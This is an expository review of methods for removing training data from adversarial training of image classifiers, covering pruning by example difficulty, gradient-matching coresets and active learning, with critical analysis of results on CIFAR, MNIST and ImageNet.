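# Removing training data from adversarial training: pruning, coresets and active learning

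## What is adversarial training, and why remove data from it?

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, so that small malicious changes to an image do not change its answer. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the training images, within a set limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered images. Adversarial training is among the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks, but it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Much of the work on reducing that computation has focused on faster attacks. A smaller body of work studies whether some of the training images can be left out.

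### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs. If an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts push the sum the same way. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sum moves by εmn, which can be large when there are many inputs, even though each pixel changes only slightly.

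Measuring robustness requires a definition of a "small" change, and most papers use one of two. Colour values in an image run from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual cap is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, usually at 128/255, or about 0.5. Under this limit, an attacker can move one value by 128 steps or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which moves each by only about 2.3 steps.

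The resulting model is measured by its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Robust accuracies under different limits are not comparable. For example, *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (Nieth, Altstidl et al., 2024) reports robust accuracies of 54.2% under the ℓ∞ limit and 73.0% under the ℓ2 limit for the same network design trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

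### The objective and the attacks

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the loss L, a measure of error, small on average over the training images x and their labels y. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that minimisation:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

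The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation δ, within the limit ε, that increases the loss most. The trainer's outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so every method approximates it, and the methods differ mainly in how much computation they use to do so.

The fastest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, computes a fresh gradient at each one, and pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. For the ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping. To test how good the PGD approximation is, Mądry and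 colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests but cannot prove that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD at 8/255, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a twenty-step attack. The same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy under ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points, and the attack still succeeded on many test images.

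TRADES, a widely used variant, makes that exchange adjustable. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error covers the images that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Boundary error covers those that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where its answer flips. (An example's distance to the nearest such boundary is its margin, a quantity that many data selection methods try to estimate.) The TRADES loss has a term for each:

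L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x′), f(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the network's prediction f(x) on the clean image and its prediction on a perturbed copy x′. A smaller λ makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

Testing needs a stronger attack than training does. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two faults in PGD as a test. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice, and the usual loss has a gradient close to zero when the network is very confident, so the attack stalls and the model looks robust when it is not. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs two versions of PGD that set their own step size and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They retested more than 50 published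 models and found lower robust accuracy than published for almost all of them, by more than ten points for 13. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it has since become the common standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that scores more than 120 defences with it. The reported robust accuracy of a pruning method tested only with PGD may therefore be several points too high.

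### What it costs

Training time depends mostly on how often data passes through the network. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, write the cost as a product of three factors:

cost = network passes per example × examples × epochs

A pass here means one gradient computation, forward through the network and back. In each epoch, or run through the training set, ordinary training needs one pass per example to update the weights. PGD training with ten attack steps needs ten passes to build the perturbation and one to update the weights, for a total of eleven. Over 300 epochs on 50,000 images, ordinary training takes 15 million passes and adversarial training takes 165 million.

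By the same formula, removing half of the images and changing nothing else reduces training to 82.5 million passes, still five and a half times as many as ordinary training. Matching ordinary training would require removing about 91% of the data. Replacing ten-step PGD with FGSM reduces the count to two passes per example, or 30 million in total, without removing any data.

For years FGSM training seemed useless because the resulting networks failed under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that much of the problem came from the starting point. Starting FGSM from a random point inside the limit, instead of from the unaltered image, raised their CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44%. With other speed-ups, they trained a model to 45% in six minutes. But the fix is fragile, since doubling the step size to 16/255 brought the figure back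 to 0%. It also gave lower robust accuracy than PGD training. In their own comparison, the best FGSM model reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, while a seven-step PGD model reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used each gradient computation twice, once for the weights and once for the perturbation, which made training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods.

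*Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022) argues that FGSM shortcuts suit only the ℓ∞ limit, while a smaller training set works with any attack and any loss. That seems to me the better argument for removing data, along with the fact that the savings multiply. A trainer who has already cut the attack to one step can still halve the remaining computation by using half the data. In practice the gain is a little smaller than the formula implies. Kaufmann and colleagues, who prune on top of FGSM training, cut a 30-minute CIFAR-10 run to about 18 minutes by using half the data.

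### The datasets, and why robust training wants more data

Three image datasets recur in this literature. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training and test images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the images are far larger. An epoch on ImageNet-1K takes about 26 times as many passes as on CIFAR-10, and each pass takes more computation. Shafahi and colleagues called standard adversarial training impractical at that scale.

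Robust training makes poor use of a small dataset. In ordinary deep learning, people train for as long as they can, since test accuracy rarely suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test data. Their CIFAR-10 model peaked at 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while its loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. Robust accuracy also fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with perturbations limited to 4/255. TRADES had the same problem. None of the usual remedies they tried clearly beat stopping early, though a method that added unlabelled images did better at some points in training.

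Researchers next tried adding more data. Nieth and colleagues recount that theoretical work had already suggested that robust classifiers need more examples than ordinary ones, and that experiments with unlabelled images supported this. Researchers then turned to generative models, which can produce any number of new CIFAR-like images. One group released five million, a hundred times the size of the original training set. Training on generated images avoided robust overfitting and set new records for robust accuracy, but it also required considerably more computation.

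The best results come from adding millions of images, which seems to conflict with removing data. The two can still be compatible if many of the images are redundant, and experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

### Four ways to save

Methods for "data-efficient" adversarial training reduce different quantities. Suppose a trainer has 50,000 images, uses ten attack steps per image, and selects half of them by some rule. Training on the full set takes 550,000 passes per epoch.

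| Approach | What it reduces | Passes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Prune permanently | Examples | 275,000 |
| Reselect a coreset every ten epochs | Examples, between selections | about 330,000 |
| Attack only half of the examples | Passes per example, on average | 300,000 |
| Label only half of the examples | Human labelling | 275,000, plus the cost of choosing |

Data pruning permanently removes examples from the training set, usually based on a score computed for each one. The trainer then doesn't have to load or store the removed examples, or generate attacks on them. But scoring also takes computation, and some scores require a complete training run on the full set before pruning can begin.

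A coreset is a subset of the training data, often weighted, that is used in place of the whole set. Dolatabadi and colleagues select a new one every few epochs, because the most useful examples change as the network changes. Each selection requires building adversarial examples for all 50,000 images, so the full dataset has to be kept. This step accounts for the additional 55,000 passes per epoch in the table. They report training two to three times faster, with a slight loss of accuracy.

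Attacking fewer examples keeps every image in training but skips or shortens the attack on some of them, typically those far from the decision boundary. The arithmetic favours this more than one might expect: skipping the attack on half of the images saves nearly as much as deleting them, and the network still learns from their clean versions. (The table leaves out the cost of deciding which images to attack.)

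Active learning aims to reduce the cost of labelling by choosing which unlabelled examples people should label. It can increase the total computation, since most versions train a model, choose a batch to label, and train again. It makes sense where labels are expensive, as with medical scans, and much less on CIFAR-10, where every example is already labelled.

### What a fair comparison needs

Any rule that discards half of the data saves the same amount of computation in later training, and choosing at random adds no computation of its own. A selection rule is therefore worth using only if the resulting model outperforms the random baseline, a model trained on a random subset of the same size.

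Nieth and colleagues scored each of the original CIFAR-10 images by how much the network's confidence in the correct label fluctuated during adversarial training. When they used this score to remove 25% of the images, robust accuracy against AutoAttack under the ℓ∞ limit was 52.6%, compared with 47.6% for random removal. When they removed 50%, it was 41.0%, compared with 44.9% for random removal. A paper that reported only the 25% results, or left out the random baseline, would have hidden the fact that the method did worse than random removal at 50%.

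Many comparisons with full-data training overlook that removing images also reduces the number of weight updates if the number of epochs is fixed. Networks update their weights once per batch. With batches of 128, the full CIFAR-10 training set gives 391 updates per epoch, or about 117,000 over 300 epochs, while half of the set gives about 59,000. If the network trained on less data ends up less robust, the cause may be the missing images, the missing updates, or both. The random baseline has the same number of updates as the selected subset, so it isolates the effect of the selection rule, but it can't separate the effect of fewer images from that of fewer updates.

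Training on the smaller set for twice as many epochs would equalise the number of updates but remove the saving, because each update takes the same compute whatever the size of the dataset. A more informative comparison is to train on all the images and stop once the run has used as much compute as the pruned run. Robust overfitting makes this a strong alternative to pruning. The CIFAR-10 model of Rice and colleagues was most robust soon after epoch 100, so stopping there would have saved the remaining compute, kept every image, and produced a more robust model than training to the end.

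## Should the easy or the hard examples be removed?

Most rules for removing training images rank them by how hard they are for the network to classify. In ordinary training, the usual choice is to remove the easy images. In adversarial training on small image sets, most of the evidence favours removing the hard ones, although in one experiment on CIFAR-10 no rule based on loss did better than random removal.

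### How to measure difficulty

Four scores recur in this literature.

| Score | What it measures | Hard examples have |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The network's error on the example, at one moment or averaged over training | A high loss |
| Misclassification frequency | The share of epochs in which the network gets the example wrong | A high share |
| Forgetting events | How often the network goes from classifying the example correctly to getting it wrong | Many events |
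| EL2N | The distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, early in training | A large distance |

EL2N is short for "error L2 norm". If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one other class 0.1, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If the two probabilities are swapped, the distance is about 1.27.

The scores often agree but can differ. If a network misclassifies an image for the first four of ten epochs and gets it right from then on, the image has a misclassification frequency of 40% and no forgetting events. An image that alternates between right and wrong has a frequency of 50% and up to five forgetting events. An image that the network never learns also has no forgetting events, so anyone who scores images by forgetting events has to treat such images separately.

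In adversarial training, difficulty can also be scored on either the clean image or the attacked one. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images both ways, by their average loss over training. Switching from clean images to PGD-attacked ones moved an image by 17 percentile places on average. Two separate PGD runs differed by about 9 places, and changing the network design moved an image by only 3 or 4. A ranking made for ordinary training is therefore an imperfect guide to which images are hard under attack.

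### Why ordinary training can do without easy examples

The best-known result on ordinary training comes from Toneva and colleagues, who counted forgetting events in 2019. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) describes their finding that a trainer can remove the examples networks forget least and largely keep the model's accuracy. An intuitive explanation is that the hard images near the decision boundary determine its position, while easy images lie far from it and have many similar images around them, so removing some easy images doesn't move the boundary.

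Unlike standard training, adversarial training requires the network to give the same answer for every image within ε of each training image. This is easy for an image far from the decision boundary, but for an image close to it, the network has to bend the boundary around the whole surrounding region, and the attacked copy may look like a member of another class.

Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into an easier and a harder half, with equal numbers from each class, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. The harder half gave higher clean accuracy under ordinary training, but the easier half gave a more robust network under PGD training, with almost no robust overfitting.

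### Removing examples early in a short run

Kaufmann and colleagues tested removing examples from either end of the ranking. They trained networks with one-step FGSM from a random starting point, as Wong and colleagues had done, and removed part of the training set once, at the third epoch. They did this early because removing random images later saved less time and didn't noticeably improve robustness.

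They compared four rules: remove images at random, remove those with the lowest loss, remove those with the highest loss, or remove equal numbers from both ends. (Their pseudocode for the last rule sorts images by how far their loss is from the mean and drops those with the lowest values. Read literally, that would remove the middle of the ranking, but their text consistently describes removing the two ends.) For random removal and the two-ended rule, they trained 30 networks per setting and tested them with AutoAttack. These are the CIFAR-10 averages:

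| Rule | Share removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 79.68% | 44.59% | 30.2 |
| Random | 20% | 73.26% | 39.63% | 25.6 |
| Both ends by loss | 20% | 70.71% | 37.84% | 26.4 |
| Random | 60% | 64.04% | 33.54% | 16.0 |
| Both ends by loss | 60% | 50.64% | 25.32% | 16.6 |

The original table labels these settings p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. Elsewhere in the same paper, p sometimes means the share kept, but here it means the share removed, since the p = 0.6 runs were the fastest. A simple calculation also supports this reading. Liu and colleagues list the method of Wong and colleagues at 15 epochs. If Kaufmann and colleagues used the same number, with three epochs on all the images and 12 on the smaller set, training should take 25.3 minutes with 20% removed and 15.7 minutes with 60% removed. The measured times for random removal are within 20 seconds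 of these estimates, and the two-ended runs took about a minute longer than estimated.

The figures in the abstract differ from those in the table because they cover different shares of the data. In the abstract, robust accuracy falls by 8 points when 40% of the data is removed at random and by 14 when training uses only 20% of the data. In the table, it falls by 5 points when 20% is removed and by 11 when 60% is removed. The two sets of figures are consistent, since the loss grows steadily, at about 5, 8, 11 and 14 points for 20, 40, 60 and 80% removed.

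The two-ended rule was worse than random removal at both shares, by 1.8 and 8.2 points. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points, so chance doesn't explain the larger gap. When Kaufmann and colleagues removed each end separately, most of the damage came from removing low-loss images, which sharply reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Removing only high-loss images was much less harmful and mainly reduced clean accuracy, but it was still slightly worse than random removal.

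They offer two explanations for why easy examples matter so much. One is that a dataset contains some mislabelled images and other outliers, which tend to have a high loss. Removing the low-loss images leaves all of these in place, so they make up a larger share of the rest. If 1% of the images were mislabelled and the trainer removed the easiest 60%, the mislabelled share would rise to 2.5%.

The other is a toy model with two kinds of feature. Each example has one robust feature, which usually matches its label, and many fragile features, each only weakly related to the label. Averaging the fragile features predicts the label more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reduce this to below 1% by shifting each one slightly. A robust classifier therefore relies on the robust feature alone, and an example has a high loss when that feature disagrees with its label.

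Suppose, for illustration, that the robust feature is right for 95% of one group of examples and 70% of another, equally large group. Removing every high-loss example takes 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, so the first group's share of the data rises from 50% to about 58%. The remaining data is better for learning the robust feature. The removed examples still had useful fragile features, which would explain why clean accuracy suffers more. Removing low-loss examples has the opposite effect.

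### Why MNIST gave a different answer

Kaufmann and colleagues got a different result on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Removing 60% of the training images from both ends gave 70.11% robust accuracy, compared with 70.05% on the full set and 65.50% for random removal. The 0.06-point difference from the full set, which they present as an improvement, is meaningless even with 30 runs, because the standard deviation between runs was more than 7 points. Random removal of 20% also gave a lower average than random removal of 60%, which suggests that the results are noisy. The advantage over random removal is more credible, at 4.6 points when 60% of the images are removed and 6.7 points when 20% are.

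They attribute the difference to how the images are distributed in each dataset. By their measures, MNIST images are packed more densely within each class than CIFAR-10 images, and the classes are about twice as far apart. Many digits are near-copies of one another, so a trainer can remove many easy ones and still have plenty left. This explanation is plausible, but they compared only two datasets, which differ in many other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that results on MNIST are a poor guide to what a trainer can safely remove from a dataset of photographs.

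### The case for removing hard examples

Dong and colleagues used a more careful score. Their "learning stability" is the share of epochs in which the network classifies an example correctly under attack:

s(x) = (number of epochs in which f(x + δ) = y) / (total number of epochs)

They trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD on all of CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, repeated this ten times, and averaged the stability rankings. They then removed growing shares of the data, either at random or starting with the least stable examples, and trained a new network from scratch each time. They stopped training early to avoid robust overfitting and tested the networks against AutoAttack.

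Random removal quickly reduced robust accuracy. Removing the hardest examples first did not. With PGD training, they could remove up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100, and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes) and lose less than one point of robust accuracy. Removing a smaller share sometimes improved it. This table shows the effect of removing the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10, with all networks tested at 8/255:

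| Training method and limit | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 83.92% → 82.26% | 48.12% → 48.24% |
| PGD, 12/255 | 76.08% → 77.85% | 48.95% → 49.22% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 81.73% → 78.16% | 48.18% → 49.35% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 76.56% → 73.53% | 45.40% → 46.85% |

The gains in robustness were small, and in three of the four settings clean accuracy fell by more than robustness rose. With TRADES at 8/255, for example, the network gained 1.2 points under attack and lost 3.6 on unmodified images. Dong and colleagues say that removing hard examples is a way to study adversarial training and shouldn't be treated as a competing training method.

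The method also takes a lot of compute. The ranking took ten complete adversarial training runs, and removing 40% of the data saves at most 0.4 of a run each time, so a trainer would need at least 25 later runs to save as much compute as the ranking used. Reusing one ranking for many networks could justify that, and Dong and colleagues found that rankings were similar across network designs and training methods.

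Their results also depended on the attack used for testing. Under PGD, networks trained on all the images looked about 2 points more robust than networks trained without the hardest 20%. Under AutoAttack and several attacks that don't use the network's gradients, that advantage was unclear or reversed. Hard examples seem to make a network more difficult for PGD to attack without making it more robust, so a researcher who tested only with PGD could wrongly conclude that removing them was harmful.

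### Overfitting to hard examples

To study why hard examples cause problems, Liu and colleagues ranked images by difficulty, measured as average loss under attack. They then trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that were either the easiest, the hardest or randomly chosen, with equal numbers from each class. With PGD training, networks trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting, and those trained on random images showed the usual amount. Networks trained on the hardest images overfitted even more and did not become robust.

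They then trained on the full set and tracked the loss for ten groups of images, sorted by difficulty. The network fitted the easiest group first. Later in training, the loss on the hardest groups fell fastest while robust accuracy on the test images declined. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that robust overfitting comes from fitting the hard examples. Dong and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since the overfitting disappeared when they removed the hard examples. On CIFAR-10, they had to remove about 30% of the images for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES.

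One part of the theory in Liu and colleagues uses a simple linear classifier. The data consists of several pairs of overlapping clouds of points, and in pair k the centres of the two classes lie at distance r_k on either side of the origin. A small r means that the classes overlap more, so the examples are harder. If the classifier trains only on examples from pair l, its error under attack over all the pairs is

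R = Σₖ pₖ · Φ(rₖ · g(r_l) − ε)

where pₖ is the share of data in pair k, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and g measures how well the learned direction lines up with the true one. When the clouds are far apart, random scatter tilts the learned direction less, so g increases with r_l and the error falls. Training on easier examples therefore gives a more robust classifier, even when the test includes hard examples. The advantage also grows with ε, which fits the idea that difficulty matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

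For neural networks, they studied the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. A network with a large constant can be easier to attack, because a small perturbation can change its output a lot. They proved a lower bound on this constant that rises with the difficulty of the training examples. They also estimated an upper bound for their trained networks. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it was about 145,000 for the network trained on the easiest images, 936,000 for the one trained on random images, and 5.7 million for the one trained on the hardest. These bounds are loose, but the three networks ranked in the same order at all six perturbation limits they tried.

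Both the linear theory and the subset experiments compare equal numbers of easy and hard examples. Someone deciding whether to prune needs to know instead whether adding hard examples to the easy ones helps. Liu and colleagues tested this by starting with the easiest images and gradually adding harder ones. The additional data helped, but only if they stopped training early.

### Are hard examples just mislabelled?

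Label noise seems to explain only part of why both groups found hard examples harmful. Liu and colleagues found some incorrect labels among the hardest images, and removing such images is simply cleaning the data. But Dong and colleagues inspected their hardest images by hand and concluded that mislabelling was not the only problem. Label errors also make up a very small share of standard datasets, far less than the 40% of CIFAR-10 that they could remove with little harm.

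They think ambiguity is the main cause. An attack on an ambiguous image of a ship may add features that really resemble an aeroplane. The network then has to label those features "ship", which damages its ability to recognise aeroplanes. To test this, they trained a robust network for 30 more epochs on images that an attack had pushed towards one chosen class. When the target was "aeroplane", robust accuracy fell on aeroplanes but held up on the other classes they compared. When they repeated this using only the easier images, they found no clear difference. This supports the ambiguity explanation, although people don't normally train robust networks with targeted attacks of this kind.

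### Why the experiments disagree

Kaufmann and colleagues found that removing high-loss CIFAR-10 images was slightly worse than random removal, while Dong and colleagues found that removing hard images was much better. Both used the same 18-layer network design and tested with AutoAttack, so neither the network nor the test explains the disagreement.

The quality of the difficulty score is the most likely explanation. A loss recorded once, at the third epoch, is a rougher measure of difficulty than an average over ten full runs. The length of training may matter too. Networks fit hard examples late, so a run of about 15 epochs may end before those examples do much damage, in which case removing them only loses data. The attacks used in training also differ. Liu and colleagues found a much smaller gap between easy and hard subsets when they trained with FGSM than with PGD, although their FGSM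 networks were not truly robust. None of these papers varies the three factors separately.

### New scores from 2025

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, propose a score that needs one training run instead of ten. It measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the image (the length of the gradient with respect to the image), averaged over the training epochs. Their method, EasyCore, keeps the images with the lowest scores. They trained networks with TRADES on these images and on random subsets of the same size, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

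| Share removed | CIFAR-10, EasyCore / random | CIFAR-100, EasyCore / random | ImageNet-100, EasyCore / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48.0% / 46.3% | 25.5% / 22.4% | not reported |
| 60% | 44.5% / 42.5% | 23.5% / 19.2% | 51.7% / 52.8% |
| 80% | 38.7% / 36.3% | 19.9% / 14.1% | 43.7% / 41.8% |
| 95% | 28.4% / 23.8% | 11.9% / 7.0% | 22.4% / 19.2% |

Keeping the easy images was better in every CIFAR setting. The lack of an AutoAttack test is a weakness, but if PGD overstates the robustness of networks trained on hard examples, as Dong and colleagues found, it would favour the random subsets. Ramesh and colleagues also give no results for the full training set, which is a more serious weakness because their comparison can't show how much each removal reduced robustness.

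The same rule had the opposite effect on clean accuracy in ordinary training. With 80% of CIFAR-10 removed, ordinary training reached 77.4% clean accuracy on the easy images and 84.6% on random ones. TRADES did slightly better with the easy images, reaching 68.1% compared with 66.9% on random ones. This is good evidence that a pruning rule developed for ordinary training can favor the wrong images in adversarial training.

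In the workshop paper *Data-Efficient and Robust Coreset Selection via Sparse Adversarial Perturbations*, Shinde and Madabhushi (2025) rank images by how sensitive the network is to a one-step attack that changes only some of the pixels. They report that keeping the most resistant images works best when very little data remains, but keeping the sensitive ones works better once the subset exceeds 20–30% of CIFAR-10. With moderate amounts of data, their scores only matched random selection. In their abstract, they describe using attacks to score the images but don't mention training on attacked images or measuring accuracy under attack, so despite its title, the paper isn't evidence about adversarial training.

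### When hard examples become useful

Removing hard examples helps less as networks get larger. Dong and colleagues removed the hardest 20% of CIFAR-10 and trained networks of increasing depth. The gain in robustness shrank until, for a large 34-layer network, removal reduced robustness. A larger network may be able to fit ambiguous images without damaging what it has learned from the rest. Network size may also explain why random selection did better on ImageNet-100 at 60% removal, since Ramesh and colleagues used a larger network there than on CIFAR. Which examples are better to remove can also change when the training set includes a million generated images.

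Another option is to keep the hard examples but reduce their influence. Liu and colleagues started with a fast training method that reached 44.5% robust accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer network. Giving less weight to hard examples raised this to 46.2%. Replacing most of each label with a running average of the network's own predictions, which makes hard examples easier to fit, raised it to 51.2%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, also soften the labels of hard examples. They found that pruning these examples can improve robustness, but it is difficult to know how many to remove. Softening the labels avoids that choice but saves no computation, because the trainer still has to attack and process every image.

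## How do coresets that match the full gradient work, and what do they cost in robustness?

Gradient-matching methods look for a small, weighted set of images that would change the network's weights in almost the same way as the full training set. Unlike scores such as misclassification frequency, which rate each image separately, these methods evaluate the subset as a whole, so they can account for two hard images that have the same effect on training. In adversarial training, these coresets have cut training time by half to two-thirds, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack has fallen by between 1 and 8 points. It is unclear how much the choice of images contributes, because training on the full set for fewer epochs also saves time.

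### What the subset has to match

Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training image i with respect to the network's weights. A step of gradient descent on the full set follows the sum of all the gᵢ. A step on a coreset S follows a weighted sum, in which image j counts γⱼ times. The aim is to make the two sums as close as possible:

min over S and γ of ‖ Σᵢ gᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼ gⱼ ‖, where j runs over the k images in S

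Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so practical methods are greedy, meaning they add one image at a time and never remove one.

The size of the gradients is also a problem, since each gᵢ has one entry for each of the network's millions of weights. The usual shortcut is to compute the gradient for the last layer only. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that layer connects 512 features to ten classes, so each gradient has about 5,000 entries, and computing it takes little more work than a forward pass.

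### CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH on four examples

Work on adversarial training repeatedly uses two greedy methods from ordinary training. To see how they differ, suppose a trainer has four examples, each with a two-entry gradient, and wants to keep two of the examples.

| Example | Gradient |
|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) |
| B | (4, 0) |
| C | (6, 0) |
| D | (0, 4) |
| Sum | (13, 4) |

*Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) proposed CRAIG, which assigns every example to the kept example with the most similar gradient and weights each kept example by the number of examples assigned to it. By the triangle inequality, the matching error can't exceed the sum of the distances between each example's gradient and that of its assigned kept example. CRAIG minimises this upper bound, so it looks for the most central examples in each cluster of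 gradients.

In the example, CRAIG picks B first because its distances to the others have the smallest total (1 + 2 + 5.66 = 8.66). Adding D then reduces the total to 3, more than adding A or C would. B represents A, B and C, so it gets a weight of 3, and D gets a weight of 1. The weighted sum is 3 × (4, 0) + (0, 4) = (12, 4). Its true error is 1, within the bound of 3.

This kind of objective is submodular, meaning that each added example helps less as the set grows. A greedy search is therefore guaranteed to find a set not much larger than the smallest sufficient one.

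GRAD-MATCH, by Killamsetty, S and colleagues (2021), reduces the matching error directly with an algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit. *PICore* (2025), which uses GRAD-MATCH to train networks on physics problems, sets out the steps:

1. Start with the full gradient as the residual, the part still to be matched.
2. Pick the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with the residual.
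3. Refit the weights of all the chosen examples, keeping them non-negative.
4. Subtract the new weighted sum from the full gradient to get the new residual, and repeat.

The inner products with (13, 4) are 39 for A, 52 for B, 78 for C and 16 for D. GRAD-MATCH picks C and gives it a weight of 13/6, or about 2.17, which leaves a residual of (0, 4). It then picks D with a weight of 1, and the error is zero. (The perfect match comes from using such short gradients, since two well-chosen examples can always match a sum with two entries.)

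GRAD-MATCH picked C first because C has the longest gradient. The length of a last-layer gradient is roughly the EL2N score times the size of the network's features, so matching pursuit tends to pick hard examples first. Dong and colleagues found the opposite useful in adversarial training. The objective also favors subsets that reproduce the effects of training on the full data, including any harm that hard examples do. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) makes the general point that gradient matching approximates the training update, so any improvement on unseen data is indirect.

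### Taking gradients under attack

Adversarial training minimises the worst-case loss on each image, so gᵢ is the gradient of a maximum over perturbations. The perturbation that reaches this maximum depends on the weights, which seems to make the gradient harder to calculate.

Danskin's theorem removes the complication because, under certain conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the maximising point, with that point held fixed. For example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, where θ is the weight and δ is the perturbation. The attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which gives a maximum loss of θ²/2, whose derivative with respect to θ is θ. Differentiating the original loss with δ held fixed gives δ, which also equals θ.

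A trainer can therefore attack each image, treat the attacked copy as an ordinary input, and pass its gradient to CRAIG or GRAD-MATCH. The gradient for TRADES needs an extra term because changing the weights changes both predictions that its penalty compares.

For neural networks, this is only an approximation, because the theorem requires the exact maximum and a loss with continuous gradients. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and common components such as ReLU units have discontinuous gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

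### The adversarial training procedure

Their method combines these parts as follows:

1. Train on all the images for a while, which they call a warm start.
2. Attack every training image using the current network.
3. Compute the last-layer gradient for each attacked image.
4. Divide the images into small batches and use CRAIG or GRAD-MATCH to select and weight whole batches.
5. Run weighted adversarial training on the selected images for T epochs, attacking them afresh at every step.
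6. Return to step 2 and select a new coreset.

Steps 2 to 4 add little time if T is large. In most of their experiments, T was 20. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, they reduced selection time further by using a one-step attack for selection and a ten-step attack for training. But with a large T, the network keeps changing for longer while the coreset stays the same. *KAKURENBO* (2023), a paper on hiding examples during ordinary training, argues that this limits what a GRAD-MATCH model can learn between selections.

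Selecting batches of 20 images instead of single images reduces the number of candidates from 50,000 to 2,500. But if the batches are random, each mixes easy and hard images, so their average gradients differ much less than those of single images. The spread shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 for batches of 20 and about 11 for the batches of 128 used with a larger network. This probably brings the selection closer to random choice. Even so, combining batch selection with a warm start gave the best trade-off between speed and accuracy in these experiments.

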